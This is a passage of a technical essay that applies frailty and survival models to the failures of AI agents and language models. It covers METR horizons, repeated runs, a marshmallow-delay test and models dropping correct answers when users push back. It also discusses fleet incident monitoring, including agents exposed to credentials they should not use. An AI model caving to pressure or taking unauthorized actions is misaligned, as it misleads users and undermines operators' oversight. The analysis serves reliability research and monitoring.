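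Mixing may also explain part of the gap between humans and agents. METR fits a separate curve to each model, but the human curve pools people of different ability, so it averages over people as well as tasks. Ord raised this possibility too. METR also left human success rates out of its calculations for these tasks because many of the human failures had causes that do not apply to models, as *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* explains. The lower shape for humans, 0.37 against 0.6 for agents, is therefore weak evidence that people are better at recovering from mistakes.

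The mix of tasks may change with length. METR's collection combines three sets: 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven research tasks of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at the boundary between the first two sets. If the people who wrote the long tasks chose ones that are easier per minute, that alone would flatten the curve.

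### METR's curve as a frailty model

The mixing example has two kinds of task. With a gamma distribution of difficulty instead, the algebra leads to the curve that METR fits. The group is now a task, and its frailty Z multiplies the hazard of every attempt that one agent makes at it. Suppose that a task with Z = 1 has a Weibull cumulative hazard, written so that it reaches 1 at time h:

H(t) = (t/h)^k

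Setting θ = 1 in the marginal survival formula, (1 + θH)^(−1/θ), gives

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

METR models the probability of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where h is the 50% horizon, β is the slope and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The two curves are identical, with β = k. A Weibull hazard would therefore produce METR's log-logistic curve if tasks of the same length differed in difficulty with a frailty variance of 1.

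The slope then gives the shape of the hazard on an individual task. METR puts the average slope for its collection at roughly 0.6. To use this number one has to know its unit, which the same post makes clear by equating a slope of 0.25 with failure odds that rise 1.28-fold for each doubling of task length. Since exp(0.25) is 1.28, the slope is the change in log odds per doubling. Converting to natural logarithms gives

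k = 0.6 / ln 2 = 0.87

This is calculated from METR's published average, and METR does not report it. We can check the slope's unit against the 80% horizon. If the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, moving from even odds of success to four to one takes 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon should be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. If the slope were 0.6 per unit of natural log task length instead, it would be about ten times shorter.

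With a shape of 0.87, the hazard falls by only 9% each time task length doubles, compared with 24% at Hamilton's 0.6. The two shapes describe nearly the same data. At the 50% horizon, a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 is as steep as a log-logistic curve with shape 0.83. The shapes differ because the whole decline is treated as a change in the hazard under a single Weibull curve, but mostly as a result of differences between tasks under the frailty version.

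With the average shapes, the curves also differ widely at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard, 18 seconds under the log-logistic curve and 3 seconds under the Weibull. The log-logistic and Weibull horizons differ by a factor of six rather than twenty, so the size of the gap depends on which fits one compares.

### Many explanations for one curve

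None of this proves that tasks have a frailty variance of 1. The log-logistic curve could equally describe tasks that are all alike, with a hazard that falls steeply on each. For any θ, one can solve the marginal survival formula for the cumulative hazard that produces the observed curve:

H(t) = (S(t)^(−θ) − 1) / θ

The table applies this to a log-logistic curve with shape 0.87. It compares the hazard on an individual task at one-quarter and four times the 50% horizon.

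| Frailty variance between tasks, θ | Later hazard as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 1.3 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.29 |

Every row gives the same success rate at every task length, so no amount of data on average success rates could show whether the hazard on an individual task falls by four fifths, stays almost flat or more than doubles. The fourth row has Ord's original constant hazard.

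The Weibull curve is no more informative. If tasks had constant hazards and their frailties followed a positive stable distribution with index 0.6, the marginal curve would be exactly a Weibull with shape 0.6. The same argument works for the human value of 0.37. (This distribution has no finite mean, so the convention that Z averages 1 has to be dropped.)

The problem arises whenever each unit contributes a single event or outcome. An analyst who sees one attempt per task cannot tell whether a failure came from a difficult task or from bad luck on an ordinary one. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs either several attempts at the same task or measured features that explain its difficulty, and using features requires further assumptions.

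### Eight attempts at each task

Kwa and colleagues at METR ran each agent about eight times on each task, with a few runs missing because of infrastructure failures. If attempts at a task are independent given its difficulty, the joint survival formula for two members of a group applies to two attempts at one task. At an agent's 50% horizon, both attempts succeed a quarter of the time if all the tasks are equally difficult, and a third of the time if θ is 1. The proportion of pairs of attempts that both succeed therefore gives an estimate of θ, and the row for that θ in the table above gives the shape of the hazard.

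With θ = 1, the chance of success at the 50% horizon varies evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, so eight attempts at a task are equally likely to produce any number of successes from zero to eight, each with probability 11%. If the tasks were equally difficult, all eight attempts would succeed on one task in 256, and exactly four would succeed on 27% of tasks.

The estimate would still depend on difficulty per minute having the same distribution at every task length. Repeated attempts show how much one-hour tasks differ in difficulty, but they cannot show whether ten-hour tasks have the same distribution.

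Another benchmark, Toolathlon, provides such data. It tested 22 models on 108 tasks that require software tools such as calendars and databases, with three runs per task for each model. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports that 65.0% of model-task pairs failed all three times, 12.5% succeeded all three times and 22.5% had mixed results. Differences between models contribute to this pattern, so the table uses Lee's figures for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded in 43.5% of its runs. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

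| Successes in three runs | Tasks observed | Expected if all tasks were equally difficult | Expected with a gamma frailty, θ = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 9 | 32 |
| 2 | 13 | 35 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 45 | 14 |
| 0 | 46 | 19 | 47 |

The tasks clearly differ in difficulty. The close fit of the last column only modestly supports the gamma distribution, because matching the rate of single and double successes used up two of the three free numbers. The θ of 2.8 also cannot be applied to METR's collection, because it includes differences in the length of Toolathlon's tasks as well as in their difficulty for their length.

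Lee interprets tasks that always fail as beyond a model's capability and tasks with mixed results as cases of unreliability. Three runs are too few to separate the two cleanly, because a model with a 10% chance of success on a task fails three times in a row 73% of the time.

Differences between tasks can also make a failure predictor look better than it is. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied repeated runs of the same agents on the same tasks. They measured prediction by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A predictor that knew only how difficult each task was for the agent reached up to 0.945 when they pooled runs across tasks. Among runs of the same task it reached exactly 0.5, because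 it gave them all the same risk score. Monitors that read the run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task early on, though they improved later. A monitor trained on pooled incidents might learn which assignments are risky but give little help in deciding which of two instances on the same assignment to stop.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Frailty models assume that an attempt's earlier mistakes do not themselves affect its later hazard. There is evidence of such an effect, known as state dependence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes the marginal hazard at a given step from the hazard of a particular run given its history, and reviews several findings consistent with a higher hazard after an error.

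*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models make more mistakes when their context contains errors from earlier turns. The experiment gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so it tested only execution. As Wang and colleagues explain, the researchers inserted wrong outputs into the history, and accuracy fell. Hidden difficulty cannot account for this, because the researchers chose which histories contained errors. Larger models were no less susceptible, but letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect, so it may be weaker in agents that reason first.

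Lee measured a similar effect in ordinary Toolathlon runs. For each task, he identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and counted a call to any other tool as a departure. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, a departure raised the probability that the next call was also a departure by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The increase was 24.7 points in runs that went on to fail and 20.7 points in runs that succeeded.

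Lee's regression compares calls within the same run, so it controls for anything that stays constant during the run, including the model, the task and a fixed frailty, but not for difficulties that come and go. If one stretch of a task requires an unusual tool several times in a row, departures will cluster there even if none of them causes the next. The 22.7 points are therefore good evidence that a constant frailty isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that one departure causes another. The departures are also only unusual tool calls, not failures or unauthorized actions.

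A third finding in the review is easier to attribute to difficulty. A coding agent built on GPT-4 eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its edits, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Edits that fail once are likely to be difficult, so the gap would appear even if the first failure didn't make later attempts more likely to fail.

State dependence should make the hazard rate rise during a run, at least at first. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In their example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failure. If contaminated runs never recover, the chance of failing at the next step, calculated from their parameters, is zero at the start, 1.1% after ten steps and 2.5% after 50. The chance rises because contaminated runs make up a growing share of those still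 going. When Wang and colleagues add a 25% chance of recovery per step, the proportion of runs that get through 100 steps rises from about 10% to 60%.

This is consistent with METR's falling curve. With a frailty variance of 2 between tasks, the hazard on an individual task more than doubles over the range in the earlier table while the marginal hazard falls. Errors could therefore compound within each of a fleet's runs while its overall failure rate seems to improve.

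State dependence also complicates the timing of an event. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of their two collections, the original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Humans did not check most of the annotations, and the study can't be used to estimate a hazard because it includes only failed runs. But it suggests that timing failures by their symptoms may place them much later than timing them by the first mistake. Lee's results are compatible with such a delay, since successful and failed runs of the same task were statistically indistinguishable in their choice of tools until more than halfway through.

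### When the incident rate falls

An operator who tracks incidents can make the same mistake as an analyst of task failures. A company might start 200 instances of one model version, each on its own long assignment. Half the instances are exposed to credentials they should not use, and these have a hazard of 0.2 a day. The others have a hazard of 0.01 a day. If the company stops each instance after its first incident, the average hazard among those still running falls from 0.105 a day to 0.014 after 20 days. No instance has become safer; the average falls because only about two of the 100 risky instances are still running.

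If the company takes the decline as a sign that its agents have become less likely to misbehave, it may start another 200 with lighter monitoring. Based on the survivors' rate, it would predict about three incidents on the first day, but it should expect 19. Giving the survivors broader permissions because of their good record would be a similar mistake. Their assignments gave them little opportunity to misbehave, and new permissions would change that.

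A frailty shared by the whole version cannot produce this decline, because all 200 instances would have the same multiplier and incidents would not remove riskier ones first. When the measured rate falls within a single version, either the instances must differ in risk or each instance's own hazard must be changing. An analyst who gives each version a frailty but ignores differences between assignments could mistake the early removal of riskier instances for agents becoming safer with time.

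The operator could learn more by restarting some of the surviving instances on the same assignments, with an empty context. If the hazard really falls with running time, their incident rate should go back up. If the decline came from selection, the rate should stay low, since the restarted instances still have the safer assignments. If earlier errors had been accumulating in the context, the rate should drop further. These effects could partly cancel, so the operator would need to compare the restarted instances with survivors left running, chosen at random from the same group.

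## Two experiments that timed language-model failures

METR's records include whether each run failed but not when. Two other groups recorded the step at which each run first went wrong and fitted survival models to those times. The failures they timed are mild ones, since in one experiment a model takes a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one, and in the other it drops a correct answer because a user objects. Still, each experiment has thousands of timed runs spread over eight or nine models, which is the kind of data a shared frailty model needs.

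### Waiting for a second marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. A run lasts up to 20 steps, and at each step the model must choose to wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating ends the run and earns one point, while waiting to the end earns two. The analysis treats runs in which the model never eats as censored at step 20.

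The experiment varied four parts of the instructions in every combination. The model played a child, an adult, a senior or a character of no stated age. The character craved marshmallows, liked them, was neutral about them or had no stated attitude. The model either saw what its peers did or was alone, and it either had to use a tool to question itself before deciding or could choose whether to use it. This gave 64 conditions for each of eight models, with 84,540 runs in all.

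Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6% of the runs ended early. (The raw count, 14,025 of 84,540, gives 16.6%. The higher figure may be an average over conditions with unequal numbers of runs.)

Eating the marshmallow is a weak stand-in for an unauthorized action. The prompt allowed the models to eat it at any time, so a model that did so gave up a point but broke no rule. A model told to play a child who craves marshmallows may be following its instructions well when it eats one. The researchers warn that differences between personas may reflect goals created by the prompt. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, so the rates are limited evidence about current agents.

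### A peak in the first minute

Because the model chooses once per step, the hazard here is an ordinary probability, the chance of eating at step t for a run that has waited until then. Bogdanov and colleagues modeled it with a logistic regression that has one row of data for each step of each run:

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α(t) + β · X

Here α(t) is a separate constant for each step, so the baseline hazard can take any shape, and X holds the experimental conditions and the model. Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio, which is close to a hazard ratio when hazards are low. For example, an odds ratio of 8.65 raises a hazard of 1% to 8.0%.

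| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child against adult | 8.65 |
| Senior against adult | 5.60 |
| No stated age against adult | 0.90 |
| Likes marshmallows against craves them | 0.45 |
| Neutral against craves them | 0.26 |
| No stated attitude against craves them | 0.24 |
| Must question itself against may do so | 1.10 |
| Alone against seeing peers | 0.99 |

The hazard was highest at the first step, when 6.2% of runs ended. Over the other 19 steps it averaged about 0.7% a step, calculated from the published totals, or a ninth as high. The personas seem to have caused most of the peak. When the researchers removed the persona instructions, the peak shrank, and in the fullest version of this test nearly every run waited to the end. Mixing the conditions would also produce part of the decline after the first step, because runs with risky personas end first.

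Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of about 17 steps for the runs that ended early, which conflicts with the early peak. But they also report an average of only 16.5 steps for all runs, and that average would be above 17 if half of the early endings had come at step 17 or later. The early peak fits the average better than it fits the median.

Seeing what peers did made no detectable difference to the hazard (p = .514). Because the researchers assigned this condition, the comparison is a fair test of whether watching other agents changes the average risk. Two opposite effects could still have cancelled out in that average. Most peers waited, so their example may have helped some runs keep waiting, while the few who ate may have tempted others to eat.

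The study also found that agents with more eating peers were more likely to eat. Contagion could explain this, but a shared frailty would produce the same pattern if the peers ran on the same model with the same persona, because an agent among many eaters would then be in a risky group. The models' explanations do not show which is responsible. Among runs that ended early, 5.0% of those that could see their peers cited them as a reason, compared with none of the isolated runs, yet the hazard was almost the same in both conditions.

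### Estimating θ by hand

Bogdanov and colleagues included the language model in their regression as a measured variable and did not estimate the frailty variance, θ. It can be estimated roughly from the number of early endings they list for each model. If a model with frailty Z has a cumulative hazard of Z times the average, then θ is the variance of the cumulative hazards across models divided by the square of their mean.

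The paper does not give the number of runs for each model. Splitting the 84,540 runs equally among the eight models would give each about 10,568. The cumulative hazard is then −ln(1 − share), where the share is the proportion of a model's runs that ended early. Everything in the table except the counts is calculated here.

| Model | Early endings | Share of runs | Cumulative hazard | Relative to the mean |
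|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 267 | 2.5% | 0.026 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B | 934 | 8.8% | 0.093 | 0.48 |
| Devstral Small | 1,183 | 11.2% | 0.119 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1,363 | 12.9% | 0.138 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,123 | 20.1% | 0.224 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 3,350 | 31.7% | 0.381 | 1.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4,545 | 43.0% | 0.562 | 2.91 |

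The mean cumulative hazard is 0.193, and its square is 0.0373. The variance, with seven in the denominator, is 0.0366. θ is therefore 0.0366 / 0.0373, or 0.98, so one early ending would roughly double the estimated hazard of the same model's other runs.

The estimate of θ depends somewhat on the equal split, and would be 0.80 if Gemini had 20% more runs than an equal share. The counts also leave out 245 early endings whose explanations the researchers could not classify, too few to change the estimate much.

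Pooling the 64 conditions probably makes θ too low. Suppose one model has ten times the hazard of another in every condition, and half of each model's runs have a persona that multiplies the hazard by nine. If the safer model's average cumulative hazard is 0.1, the pooled survival rates will make the riskier model look only 7.3 times as dangerous, because most of its runs with the risky persona end early and each run can count as only one failure.

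Having only eight models is a much bigger limitation. Each model has about ten thousand runs, so the chance error in its cumulative hazard is tiny, and nearly all the uncertainty about θ comes from the choice of models. Fitting a gamma distribution to the eight cumulative hazards by maximum likelihood gives a θ of 1.4 instead of 0.98, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 3.5. One early ending raises the hazard of the same model's other runs by 65% at the lower end of that interval and more than quadruples it at the upper end. Leaving out GPT-4o mini, which almost never ate the marshmallow, halves the estimate from 1.4 to 0.7.

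Even this interval may be too favorable, because it treats the eight models as independent draws from a gamma distribution. Having few groups can also cause downward bias. *Impact of model misspecification in shared frailty survival models* (2018) suggests reducing this bias with restricted maximum likelihood, a variant of the method, but that would not make up for the shortage of models.

### Models that fail at different times

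The hand estimate uses only totals, so it ignores when each model's runs ended. Bogdanov and colleagues describe three shapes of hazard curve. GPT-4o mini had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a spike in the first two or three minutes. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral had an early peak and a second rise between minutes 14 and 19. The grouping is not entirely consistent, since Qwen3 appears with the flat curves in one table and with the early spikes in an appendix.

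A frailty cannot turn one of these curves into another. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) makes this objection to frailty models in general, arguing that a constant multiplier raises or lowers the whole curve and so cannot represent the difference between early and late risk.

This would mislead an operator who updates on each incident. If a model's hazard spikes early, a few failures in the first minutes raise the estimated hazard for the whole run, even though the surviving instances are already past the dangerous period. If the hazard has a second peak, the quiet middle of the run lowers the estimate just before the risk rises again.

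One remedy is a *stratified* model, which gives every group its own baseline curve and assumes only that measured variables, such as the persona, have the same multiplier in every group. *Individual participant data meta-analysis of intervention studies with time-to-event outcomes*, a review of methods for combining medical trials, notes that stratifying needs fewer assumptions than a frailty but uses the data less efficiently when there are many small groups. The marshmallow data has ten thousand runs per model, so efficiency is hardly a concern and stratification would suit it well.

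### A coefficient for each model, or a frailty

The regression by Bogdanov and colleagues gives each language model its own coefficient, a *fixed effect*, and assumes nothing about how the coefficients are distributed. A frailty model would instead treat the eight language models as a sample from a larger population and estimate how much that population varies.

For the eight models themselves, the choice makes little difference. GPT-4o mini had 15 early endings. At the average model's hazard, its runs would have had a total cumulative hazard of about 2,040 (10,568 × 0.193). With θ at 1, its estimated frailty is (1 + 15)/(1 + 2,040), or 0.0078, close to the crude ratio of 15/2,040, or 0.0074. The other models have so many events that the starting assumption matters even less.

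The approaches differ when a ninth model arrives. Fixed effects give no prediction for it, because its coefficient can't be estimated until it has runs of its own. A frailty model with θ at 1 gives a 90% probability that between 1% and 44% of the new model's runs will end early. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but the operator can start from it and revise it after the first incidents.

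The fixed-effect approach also prevents a developer from estimating the effect of anything that is constant within a model, such as its size or training method, because each model already has its own coefficient. *Comparison of statistical models for estimating intervention effects based on time-to-recurrent-event* notes the same limitation for stratification in trials that group patients by care home, and describes frailty as more appropriate when the groups come from a larger population. Successive versions from one developer fit that description only loosely, because they inherit so much from one another.

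### Correct answers under pressure

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long models keep giving correct answers when challenged. Nine models could be compared on its benchmark of 700 questions. Whenever a model's first answer was correct, a simulated user challenged it up to eight times, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The event is the first wrong answer, and conversations without one by the eighth challenge are censored. The data contain 36,951 turns.

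The main explanatory variable is *semantic drift*, a measure of how much the user's messages change in meaning. Software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the distance between the lists for two successive messages, and cumulative drift is the running total of these distances. Both measure changes in the user's messages, not in the model's answers.

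Li and colleagues compared several kinds of survival model. The Cox model lets the baseline hazard take any shape and estimates a constant multiplier on it for each measured variable. In accelerated failure time models, the variables instead stretch or compress the time to failure. The researchers also fitted a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees. The concordance index in the table is the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two conversations fails first, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

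| Model | Concordance index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox, without interactions | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, with interactions between model and drift | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Log-logistic accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.187 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

All of these models rank conversations about equally well, so the case for accelerated failure time rests on the Brier scores. The Cox scores look suspicious because giving every conversation a 50% chance of failure would score 0.25, better than either Cox model. The Cox models' error also climbs from 0.12 at the first challenge to about 0.45 at the eighth, as it would if they predicted that hardly any conversation would ever fail. The poor scores may therefore come from how the researchers obtained the predictions.

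The accelerated failure time scores have the opposite problem. The log-normal version has an error of 0.000 at the eighth challenge, which is too low for a real forecast. These fits use one set of drift figures for each whole conversation. If those figures include cumulative drift up to the failure, they reveal how long the conversation lasted, because cumulative drift adds up more distances in a longer conversation.

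### What a failed proportional-hazards check means

The Cox model assumes proportional hazards: each variable multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout. In Li and colleagues' tests of this assumption, prompt-to-prompt drift failed in both Cox models (p = .032 and .021), while cumulative drift passed (p = .156 and .089). They conclude that the risk of failure accelerates as a conversation goes on.

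The check can't support that conclusion, because a Cox model already allows the baseline hazard to rise or fall in any way. A failed check shows only that the multiplier for drift changes over time.

An unobserved frailty can also make a constant multiplier appear to change. Suppose a large shift triples the hazard of every conversation, and that conversations differ in frailty with θ = 1. With H as the cumulative hazard of conversations without the shift, the observed ratio of hazards is

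3 · (1 + H) / (1 + 3H)

The hazard ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 by the time H reaches 1, because the shift removes the frailest conversations sooner. The effect of drift would appear to fade even though it stayed the same in every conversation.

*Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* shows that when units are not grouped, a multiplier that changes over time and a hidden frailty explain such data equally well. Grouped data help distinguish the two explanations because, under the frailty explanation, the ratio of hazards stays constant over time between two members of the same group and changes only between members of different groups. In this language-model study, an analyst could compare conversations about the same question or with the same model.

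The simpler Cox model includes a separate gamma frailty for each conversation. A conversation has at most one first failure, so no two failure times share a frailty value, and the fit cannot show whether one model's conversations fail together. Li and colleagues do not report the frailty's variance in their results.

### Why accumulated drift looks protective

In the Cox model with interactions, more prompt-to-prompt drift went with a higher hazard, with ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Most surprisingly, more cumulative drift went with a lower hazard, with ratios between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have adapted to the changing topic after several shifts in a conversation. They also mention that the pressure may weaken.

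Survivor selection could produce the same result, and the interaction model has no frailty term to account for it. Suppose half the conversations are firm and half are shaky, and earlier drift has no effect on later answers. After a small shift in the user's messages, 5% of firm conversations and 20% of shaky ones fail. A large shift triples both figures.

| After three rounds of | Shaky share of survivors | Failures at a small fourth shift |
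|---|---|---|
| Large shifts | 9% | 6.4% |
| Small shifts | 37% | 10.6% |

Conversations with more cumulative drift now have a 40% lower hazard, and this hazard ratio of 0.6 is in the middle of the published range. The hazard is lower because the large shifts have removed most of the shaky conversations, not because any conversation has adapted.

Li and colleagues also describe conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median of 4.2 rounds before failure, compared with 7.8 or more for low-risk ones. If that description is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with hazard ratios below 1, which would indicate protection.

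Researchers could separate adaptation from selection by writing the earlier rounds themselves. For each question, they would prepare two histories, one with large shifts and one with small shifts, keep the model's correct answer intact in both, and then send the same next challenge. No conversation could drop out before the test, so if the model still failed less often after the large shifts, adaptation would be the better explanation. The limitation is that a model reading a scripted history has not itself resisted the earlier challenges.

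A second approach would be to run the same model on the same question many times, with the challenges in different orders, and compare only those runs. Any lasting tendency of that model to hold firm on that question would then be the same in every run. The benchmark already supports part of this. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, shuffled the order of the eight challenges in one experiment and repeated a single challenge in another.

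In their comparison, accuracy was fairly stable when the user repeated one message but fell sharply for Claude and Qwen when the messages varied. Varied messages produce more drift, but they also expose a model to the challenge it handles worst. Llama, for example, was especially sensitive to claims of expertise. If a survival model includes drift but not message type, sensitivity to one type of message could look like a reaction to sudden change.

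### One factor for the model and one for the question

Li and colleagues gave all nine models the same questions. Each conversation therefore belongs to two groups, one formed by its model and the other by its question. Hard drives do not have this structure, since each drive belongs to only one drive model. When every member of one set of groups can meet every member of another, statisticians call the two factors *crossed*, and the frailty model becomes

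h(t | Z, W) = Z · W · h0(t)

Here Z is the model's frailty and W is the question's. Both have mean 1, and their variances are θm and θq, respectively. A pliable model has a high Z on every question, and a question on which models easily abandon correct answers has a high W for every model.

The two variances show how much one failure should change the estimate for another conversation. The table gives the increase at the start of the conversations, before selection has any effect. The example assumes θm = 0.5 and θq = 2.

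| What two conversations share | Hazard of one multiplied by, after the other fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The model | 1 + θm | 1.5 |
| The question | 1 + θq | 3 |
| Both | (1 + θm)(1 + θq) | 4.5 |

For a fleet of agents, the model version corresponds to the model and the assignment corresponds to the question. In the example, an incident would be a stronger warning about other versions on the same assignment than about the same version on other assignments, so the operator should check the assignment first.

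Crossed frailties are harder to fit than a single frailty, for which the likelihood splits into a separate part for each group and the gamma formula solves each part. When frailties are crossed, every question links all nine models, so the likelihood does not split and software has to approximate it. The approximation is manageable at the scale of current benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a related statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on 1,117 tasks, with separate terms for the model, the task, the benchmark and the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). It analyzed success rather than time, but a discrete-time hazard model is also a regression on yes-or-no outcomes, so the same methods apply.

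### When the analysis leaves one factor out

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose there are two models, one firm and one pliable, and equal numbers of easy and hard questions. At every challenge, however many came before, the firm model has a 1% chance of failing on an easy question and a 9% chance on a hard one. The pliable model's chances are three times as high, at 3% and 27%.

| Factor left out | Group | Failures at first challenge | Failures at eighth challenge |
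|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Firm model | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Question | Pliable model | 15.0% | 5.9% |
| Model | Easy questions | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Model | Hard questions | 18.0% | 12.2% |

If an analyst leaves the question out of the analysis, both models appear to grow firmer under pressure. The pliable model's hazard also falls from three times to one and a half times the firm model's, because hard questions leave its risk set faster. The analyst might wrongly conclude that the models become more alike as conversations continue. Li and colleagues include each question's subject and difficulty level, which should remove part of this error, but two college-level chemistry questions can still differ in how hard they are.

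Leaving out the model distorts the comparison between questions in a similar way. A hard question's hazard starts at nine times that of an easy one and falls to about six times. For an operator, the more serious error is that conversations about different questions appear independent. After seeing a model fail in one conversation, the operator would then have no reason to expect failures in its others, even if the weakness lay in its training.

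The errors grow when models face different questions. In Li and colleagues' study, a conversation begins only if the first answer was correct, and in *Firm or Fickle?* the share of correct first answers ranged from 65% for Llama to 85% for Claude. The less accurate models therefore probably began conversations on easier questions. In the invented example, if the pliable model got only the easy questions right at first, its hazard would be 3% and the firm model's 5%, so the analysis would wrongly rank the pliable model as firmer. A company could get a similarly reversed ranking if it gives its newest version the hardest assignments.

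Omitting a group factor can also distort the estimated effects of measured variables. *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies* simulated pairs in which an exposure doubled the hazard. When the analysis ignored the pairing, the hazard ratio it was estimating fell from 2 to about 1.55. Omitting the group factor can instead inflate the ratio if the variable is more common in some groups than in others. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) studied how long lines of source code last before someone changes them. It found a hazard ratio of 1.16 for its night-time variable across many projects, but 1.06 within one project. Projects differed greatly, with an estimated frailty variance of 1.45, so part of the apparent effect of working at night probably came from differences between projects.

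Differences between tasks also make an average less precise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 for the success rate. Allowing for differences between tasks nearly triples it, to 0.073, and more runs of the same tasks would barely reduce it.

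In a crossed design, estimating each variance requires many groups of the corresponding kind. Seven hundred questions should give a good estimate of θq, but nine models leave θm about as uncertain as in the marshmallow data, and adding questions would not help. Researchers would also need to run a model on the same question at least twice to tell bad luck from that model's weakness on that question.

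## Pairs of agents given the same mission

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran pairs of agents on thousands of missions. In some runs both agents used the same model, and in others they used different models. The researchers recorded whether each agent failed but not when. The gamma frailty model has a version for such pass/fail data, so θ can still be estimated from the results.

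### Missions, contracts and arms

Each mission was a retail or financial task from one of six generators. Breaching any hard clause in an agent's contract counted as a hard failure. The clauses covered order arithmetic, refund policy and promotional caps in retail, and transaction limits, watchlist screening and mandatory disclaimers in finance. Ordinary code scored every output, so no judging model could introduce correlated errors. The estimates pool failures that come close to unauthorized actions, such as ignoring a transaction limit, with simple mistakes, such as adding up an order wrongly.

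The agents were arranged in three ways. In series, one agent handed its output to a second, and both had to pass. In parallel, two agents worked on the mission separately, and only one had to pass. In two-of-three, three agents worked separately, and two had to pass.

Each arrangement had three arms. One agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The other ran Mistral Small 24B in the first arm, Ministral 8B from the same vendor in the second, and Gemma 3 12B from a different vendor in the third. The series arms had 6,000 missions each, and the researchers used them to test hypotheses they had fixed beforehand. They treated the other two arrangements as secondary.

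### From four counts to θ

These are the counts for the same-model series arm:

| | Second agent failed | Second agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| First agent failed | 2,177 | 189 |
| First agent passed | 52 | 3,582 |

The first agent failed 39.4% of missions and the second 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed a mission, both did 90% of the time.

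The pass rates are 0.6057 and 0.6285, and both agents passed on 0.5970 of missions. The correlation between the two outcomes is therefore

(0.5970 − 0.6057 × 0.6285) / √(0.6057 × 0.3943 × 0.6285 × 0.3715) = 0.92

To estimate θ, treat each mission as a group with two members and a pass as survival to the end. The agents have different roles, so each needs its own baseline. *Modeling unobserved heterogeneity in multistate event history data* gives a form of the joint survival that uses only the members' marginal survival. For two members it is

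S_AB = (S_A^(−θ) + S_B^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

This has no simple solution for θ, but trying several values is enough:

| θ | Both pass | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 21.2% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| 24 | 59.7% | 36.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 37.0% |

A θ of 24 reproduces the data, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 27 that reflects only sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not fit a frailty model, so this and the other values of θ below are calculated from their published results. Large values of θ are hard to compare, because raising θ from 10 to 50 changes the predicted joint failures by only three percentage points.

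### Why θ is so large

A θ of 24 gives a cross-ratio of 25. In this experiment, the first agent's failure raised the second's chance of failing on the same mission from 37% to 92%, a factor of about 2.5. The cross-ratio does not mean that one copy's failure makes every other copy of the model 25 times as dangerous.

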